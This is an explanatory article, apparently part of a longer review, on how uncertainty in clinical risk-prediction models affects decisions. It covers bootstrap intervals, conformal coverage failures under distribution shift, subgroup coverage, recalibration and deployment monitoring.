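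His estimated risk fell because the median of the bootstrap estimates was 0.043. This is possibly because models built from resampled data, with some patients repeated, make more extreme predictions and push low risks lower. Statisticians often treat such a shift as a sign of bias in the original estimate and correct the estimate in the opposite direction, which here would give 0.055. The example shows that a small change can reverse a decision near the threshold, but it is weak evidence that this man should avoid a biopsy.

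Using the mean seems to help when data are scarce. In tests by Sadatsafavi and Riley on heart attack data, with 250 patients and a treatment threshold of 2%, one version of their method was as useful for decisions as an ordinary estimate from about 327 patients. But in their simulated data, the mean did slightly worse at the highest of three thresholds.

### Is the estimate enough for a decision?

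If only the mean matters, a doctor could reasonably ask why anyone needs the interval. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, say that someone who has to decide now should choose the option with the highest expected benefit, regardless of uncertainty. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) makes the same point about predictions in general, and adds that researchers have no broadly accepted way to evaluate a distribution over probabilities. Gerds and Kattan, in a book chapter on medical risk models, say that confidence intervals for predicted probabilities have "limited usefulness", mainly because they are hard to interpret.

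Uncertainty does matter if the decision can wait. Suppose the biopsy patient's risk is equally likely to be 0.010 or 0.084. The mean is 0.047, so without more information he should decline. If he could learn which risk is correct, he would have the biopsy if it were 0.084, for a benefit of 20 × 0.084 − 1 = 0.68. Averaged over both cases, the information is worth 0.34 of an unnecessary biopsy. If his risk were certainly between 0.045 and 0.049, learning it more exactly would be worth nothing.

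Riley and colleagues suggest that an inconclusive distribution might be a reason to get more information about a patient, which seems only partly right. This kind of uncertainty shrinks when researchers collect data on more patients, and the man's doctor cannot do that during a consultation. The doctor can order a scan, but a scan may be just as valuable when the interval is narrow, because it adds information the model never had. A wide interval is therefore a better reason to do more research, or not to rely on the model, than to test a particular patient.

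Interval width alone is also a poor guide to whether a model is good enough. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* gives the example of statins, which doctors typically consider once ten-year cardiovascular risk reaches 0.1. An interval from 0.3 to 0.95 may be acceptable because every value in it supports treatment. The interval from 0.05 to 0.3 is much narrower but may not be acceptable, because it includes values on both sides of 0.1.

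### Risks that depend on the model

A more basic objection is that the interval leaves out most of the uncertainty. Besides drawing different training samples, Barreñada and colleagues built ovarian cancer models with 33 choices of model type and settings, 6 ways of defining and handling the data, and data from 3 hospitals. They trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 samples. The table shows the average width of the middle 95% of one patient's estimates. It also shows the share of models that differed from the majority on whether the risk reached 0.1, a common threshold in ovarian cancer diagnosis.

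| Training patients | Width, sampling only | Width, all sources | Disagreement, sampling only | Disagreement, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

With 10,000 patients, an interval that accounted only for sampling variation would be about a tenth as wide as the full range, and a doctor could easily mistake it for near certainty. The average AUROC was 0.92 or 0.93 throughout, so population-level performance did not show how uncertain one patient's risk was.

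The full range is also an imperfect measure, because it includes some poorly calibrated models that a careful developer might have rejected. But Barreñada and colleagues did not vary the six predictors, and they think they probably underestimated the uncertainty. Any such range depends on which alternatives the researchers consider reasonable. Steyerberg, a coauthor of the study, concludes that uncertainty cannot be fully quantified, and lists as an open question whether this uncertainty would change the best decision.

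Changing a model's predictors also changes the group whose risk it estimates. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) argues that nobody therefore has a unique risk. Suppose 30% of a large group have an event, and a new blood test divides the group into equal halves with rates of 10% and 50%. A model without the test correctly gives everyone a risk of 30%, perhaps with an interval from 28% to 32%. A model with the test correctly gives each person a risk of 10% or 50%, both outside that interval. An interval around one model's estimate therefore doesn't limit what another good model might estimate for the same person.

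Barreñada and colleagues want doctors to acknowledge the uncertainty and use the estimate to inform a shared decision, not to dictate it. They do not conclude that doctors should abandon such models. A model can improve decisions across a population even if another, equally useful model would lead to different decisions for some of the same patients.

### What to tell a patient

Riley and colleagues recommend that developers always quantify uncertainty, but they don't recommend that doctors always present it to patients. Reviewers and regulators can use the quantified uncertainty to identify models built from too little data. Patients often find even a single risk hard to understand, and some research suggests that more uncertainty may increase anxiety or reduce trust.

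Some patients want to know how uncertain their estimated risk is. Riley and colleagues consulted a group for people affected by Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer. One member, whose family had been told of a "70% chance of survival," later wondered how reliable the figure was and thought that an interval might have changed the treatment. The member accepted that others might not want this information, especially if only one treatment was available.

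The same interval can also matter differently to different people. In another example from Riley and colleagues, a man's estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.005, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.10. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might decide that even the upper end does not justify a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might ask for more information. A doctor who shows a patient the interval should explain that it assumes the model's predictors and design are right, because a label such as "95% interval" does not make that clear.

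## Patients unlike those the model learned from

All the uncertainty estimates described so far come from data on earlier patients, and they can be wrong for patients who differ from that group. When a model is used at a new hospital, its intervals often contain a far smaller share of outcomes than their stated coverage, and its uncertainty may not rise enough to warn anyone. Recalibrating the model on local patients can restore average coverage, but it doesn't ensure good coverage for every group.

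### Why coverage changes

Distribution shift is a change in the data between a model's development and its use. It breaks the exchangeability that conformal prediction requires, because a new patient's error is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors. For example, if errors are normally distributed and 30% larger at a new hospital than in the calibration data, 90% intervals contain only 79% of outcomes there.

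A different mix of patients can be enough. Suppose intervals cover 92% of outcomes in nine tenths of patients and 72% in the rest:

0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%

Overall coverage is exactly on target, but the miss rate in the smaller group is nearly three times the target rate. If that group makes up half the patients at another hospital, overall coverage falls to 82%, even though neither group has changed.

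Measurements also differ between hospitals. Shashikumar and colleagues name differences in missing data caused by hospital workflow as a main reason why models get worse at new sites. Instruments can differ too, and if a new laboratory's results are one σ higher and the forecasts don't rise with them, 90% intervals cover about 74% of the results.

Finally, a better treatment might halve the death rate among patients whose records look the same as before. A check of the model's inputs cannot detect this, because only the outcomes have changed. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) adds that clinicians may change their behavior in response to a model's predictions, which can make its calibration drift further.

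### The 2020 test of unfamiliar patients

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested whether uncertainty could identify unfamiliar patients in intensive care records. The models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data and estimated uncertainty with methods that included dropout sampling, ensembles and Bayesian networks. For comparison, the study added two models that learn what typical records look like without predicting any outcome. It measured success by AUROC, here the chance that an unfamiliar patient has higher uncertainty than a familiar one.

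- **Corrupted data.** They multiplied one randomly chosen input by 10 to 10,000. Most of the mortality models became more certain, and AUROC fell well below 0.5. The models of typical records detected the corruption.
- **Missing groups.** They left groups such as newborns, emergency admissions or people with epilepsy out of the training data, then tested the models on them. Only newborns were easy to detect, even for the models of typical records.
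- **Another dataset.** They trained on records from one Boston hospital and tested on records from many US hospitals, then did the reverse. The models of typical records did best. A few mortality models did well in one direction but not in the other.

Models trained without emergency admissions predicted deaths among these patients with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for most models on patients like those in their training data. Despite this drop, the models' uncertainty estimates were barely better than chance at distinguishing emergency admissions from the other patients.

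Ulmer and colleagues explain that a classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, which can extend indefinitely beyond the data. Suppose three models in an ensemble calculate the log-odds of death as 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 times a standardized laboratory value. At a value of 2, they predict risks of 69%, 73% and 77%. At a value of 20, which is probably a typing error, all three predict more than 99.9%. The predictions are more confident and closer together at 20 than at 2.

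Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved more generally that, under mild conditions, the uncertainty of a common type of neural network settles at a fixed level as an input grows without limit. Ensembles have the same problem. The proof concerns extreme values, so it doesn't explain the failure with emergency admissions. A more likely reason in such cases is that the group's records are scattered among those of other patients, as Ulmer and colleagues found for elective admissions.

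Newer measures of uncertainty don't seem to have solved this. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports that its measure separates newborns from adult intensive care patients with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.802 for mutual information, but newborns were the easy group to detect in 2020. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem is fundamental, because high uncertainty is not the same as unfamiliarity. A model can be uncertain about a familiar patient whose condition is ambiguous and confident about an unfamiliar one.

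Models also do not always make larger errors on unfamiliar patients. The two datasets in the 2020 study barely overlapped, yet the mortality models ranked patients well in both. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, however, moving mortality models between two hospitals lowered AUROC by roughly 6 to 11.5 points on a scale of 100.

### Coverage at new sites

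Several recent studies directly test whether coverage holds when a model is applied to patients unlike those it learned from. For yes-or-no outcomes, conformal prediction gives a prediction set that can contain one outcome, both or neither.

*Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (Shukla, Tib and Garg, 2026) tested forecasts of death from sepsis based on gene activity in blood. It used data on 936 patients from four studies and held out each study in turn. With 7,660 genes as inputs, 90% prediction sets covered only 56.4% of outcomes on average. The published averages imply that coverage was above 90% in at least one study and averaged 43% or less in the others.

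When Shukla and colleagues combined the genes into 50 scores for biological pathways, coverage was 91.0%. This high coverage is of limited use because the model's AUROC was only 0.56. In the study, 73.5% of patients survived. If sets with a single outcome were right at that same rate, about two thirds of patients would need a set with both outcomes for coverage to reach 91.0%.

Three studies of diagnosis, not forecasting, found similar drops with a 90% target:

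| Diagnosis | Coverage, original data | Coverage, new data |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease, five models | 80–98% | 21–25% |
| Diabetic retinopathy, worst result | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Skin lesions | 90.4% | 84.2% |

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) presents the kidney figures as a stress test rather than a formal validation. In the training data, 62.5% of patients had kidney disease, compared with 23 of the 97 new patients (23.7%). Seven of the 24 inputs were missing for the new patients, so Eniolade filled in typical values from the training data. One model's prediction sets each contained a single outcome, which was correct for 23.7% of the new patients. Predicting kidney disease for all 97 would give exactly this result. Because no set contained both outcomes, nothing in the sets would have warned a doctor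 that the predictions were unreliable.

The retinopathy result is from *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*. The skin study is *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*. In that study, uncertainty rose on the new images, with the average set growing from 1.56 to 1.89 diagnoses, but not enough to maintain coverage.

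### Coverage by sex, ethnicity and age

Coverage can also fail for some groups within the population a model learned from. In *Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk*, Felizzi (2026) used data on 1,381 adults from a US population survey to estimate blood measurements from physical activity, diet and personal characteristics. For HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months, the most accurate model's 90% intervals contained the true value for 88.4% of people. Coverage was 71.9% for Mexican American participants and at least 87% for every other group by sex or ethnicity. Coverage reached 90% in every group for a marker of inflammation, but was below 90% in every group for triglycerides, a blood fat.

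The HbA1c result closely resembles the hypothetical example. If 20.8% of the 276 people in the test set were Mexican American, as in the whole sample, that is about 57 people, of whom 41 were covered. Coverage for everyone else would then be about 93%.

With 57 people and a true coverage of 90%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. The shortfall of 18 points is more than four times as large, so the choice of test participants is unlikely to explain it. However, Felizzi used a single random split of the data, and another split could give a different figure.

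*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found a similar pattern by age and sex. Coverage was about 94% for women and 86% for men, and it fell from 99% at ages 18–39 to 82% at 60 and over. The prediction sets were therefore least reliable for the people most likely to have cardiovascular disease.

### Deferral on unfamiliar eye images

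*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compares two ways of passing difficult cases to a doctor. The models diagnosed glaucoma from photographs of the eye rather than forecasting an outcome. In learned deferral, the model learns during training to give "defer" as an extra answer. The alternative is to defer cases whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, as in the intensive care studies.

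On images like those in the training data, the two learned methods at first deferred the right cases, but accuracy on the remaining images began to fall once one method had deferred about 15% of images and the other about 40%. One of them mostly deferred eyes with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Accuracy rose steadily with more deferral for three of the five uncertainty-based methods, but dropout sampling made it worse.

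The researchers then blurred the test images or added noise. Blurring had little effect, but only two uncertainty-based methods still worked as intended on the noisy images. One was a Bayesian network whose uncertainty values were so small that the threshold would have to be set in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

Wundram and Baumgartner also tried real images from a camera that was not in the training data. No model classified these acceptably, so they did not examine deferral on them. This leaves out the most important test, because a model that classifies poorly could still be safe if it were uncertain enough to defer nearly all the images to a doctor. Their results favor uncertainty over learned deferral for artificial noise, but do not show whether the same is true for a new camera.

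### Recalibration on local data

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate the intervals on local patients whose outcomes are known. When Shukla and colleagues calibrated on patients from the held-out study, coverage came close to 90%. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, a diagnostic study, recalibration on 1,000 images from a new source gave 90.2% coverage on another 1,000.

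Researchers who have no local outcomes can give more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new patients. This can correct for a different patient mix, but not for a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, on diagnosing types of pancreatic cancer, reports 84.7% coverage both with and without such weights, below the 95% target.

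Recalibration doesn't make the predictions more accurate. If a model works poorly at a new hospital, it can reach the target only with wide intervals or sets that contain several outcomes.

### Separate intervals for each group

Calibrating each group separately can correct differences in coverage between groups. In the cardiovascular study, this brought coverage to 90% in every group, but the share of the oldest group that the model passed to clinicians rose from 58.6% to 71.2%. In the youngest group, 9.5% of people received an empty set, because nearly every prediction for them had been right and coverage could fall to 90% only if some sets contained no outcome. Keeping the original calibration for the youngest group, as the study recommends, seems clearly better.

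Small groups are harder to calibrate. With 16 calibration patients, as for Asian participants in the brain-scan study by Tassopoulou and colleagues, the largest of the 16 scores sets the interval. True coverage then has a 7% chance (0.85¹⁶) of being below 85% and a 28% chance of being above 98%. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) found that calibrating 12 groups separately widened the differences in coverage. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), which tested forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, separately calibrated intervals covered too few outcomes in 71% of high-risk subgroups. Other methods protect groups better, but *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) notes that they often need much larger prediction sets.

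Good coverage for a group can also hide differences between hospitals. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths in intensive care using records from 82 US hospitals, and calibrated separately for patients with and without a particular measurement. The table shows how many percentage points closer to 90% this brought coverage in whichever of the two groups had worse coverage.

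| Model | All test hospitals together | Average within hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.91 | 0.45 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.34 | −0.23 |
| Neural network | 1.17 | 0.04 |

Most of the improvement disappeared within individual hospitals. For logistic regression and the neural network, this was mainly because errors in opposite directions cancel when researchers pool data across hospitals.

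### Intervals that adjust over time

A model can also adjust its intervals after each outcome. *OmniST* (2026), a paper on forecasting from sensor networks, describes a rule by Gibbs and Candès:

new α = old α + γ × (target α − miss)

Here α is the miss rate allowed for the next interval, "miss" is 1 if the last outcome fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast α adjusts. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises α by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one outcome in ten is a miss.

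Adjusting the intervals as outcomes arrive keeps long-run coverage near the target even without exchangeability, but the intervals become wider when errors grow. The guarantee is only an average over time, so the intervals can still miss too often for one group of patients. The method suits glucose forecasts better than a two-year cancer forecast, where the first correction would have to wait two years.

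### Detectors and monitoring

The sepsis model COMPOSER uses a separate conformal detector to withhold scores for unfamiliar patients. The detector also catches some data entry errors. Shashikumar and colleagues report that in-hospital sepsis deaths fell by a relative 17% after two emergency departments introduced the model, but this doesn't show how much the detector contributed.

Detecting a change in a hospital's patient population is easier than identifying one unfamiliar patient. If uncertainty is normally distributed and separates new from familiar patients with an AUROC of only 0.55, its average is about 0.18 standard deviations higher in the new group. This difference is too small to identify one new patient, but it is about four standard errors when uncertainty is averaged over 500 patients.

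*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor that uses groups of patients in this way. It compares the predictions of many sampled versions of a model with the model's main predictions and raises an alarm if they disagree unusually often. The accuracy of a model of 14-day hospital mortality barely changed after 2018, and the monitor raised few false alarms. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the model only on adults aged 18–52 and tested it on other ages, accuracy fell and the monitor detected the problem.

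The monitor was unreliable with few patients. On heart disease data from different hospitals, it detected the shift 69% of the time with 50 patients, but the standard deviation between runs was 33 percentage points. Because it uses only inputs, it could also miss a new treatment that changes outcomes among otherwise similar patients.

### How many local patients a check needs

A hospital therefore still has to compare predictions with outcomes. For n independent patients and true coverage c, the standard error of measured coverage is

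√(c(1 − c)/n)

With 100 patients and true coverage of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so measured coverage would usually be between 84% and 96%. A sample of that size is enough to detect a collapse like the one in the kidney study, but not a drop of a few points. Estimating coverage to within 3 points with 95% confidence takes about 384 patients. If a group makes up a tenth of patients, the same precision for that group takes about 3,840 patients in total.

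These are numbers of patients, not forecasts. For rare outcomes, the hospital also needs enough patients who had the outcome to check coverage among them separately. In one of You and colleagues' tests, overall coverage was 89.5%, but the prediction sets included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. The hospital cannot test the recalibration on the same patients it used to recalibrate, so if it recalibrates on 400 patients, it needs about 400 more to find out whether the recalibration worked.
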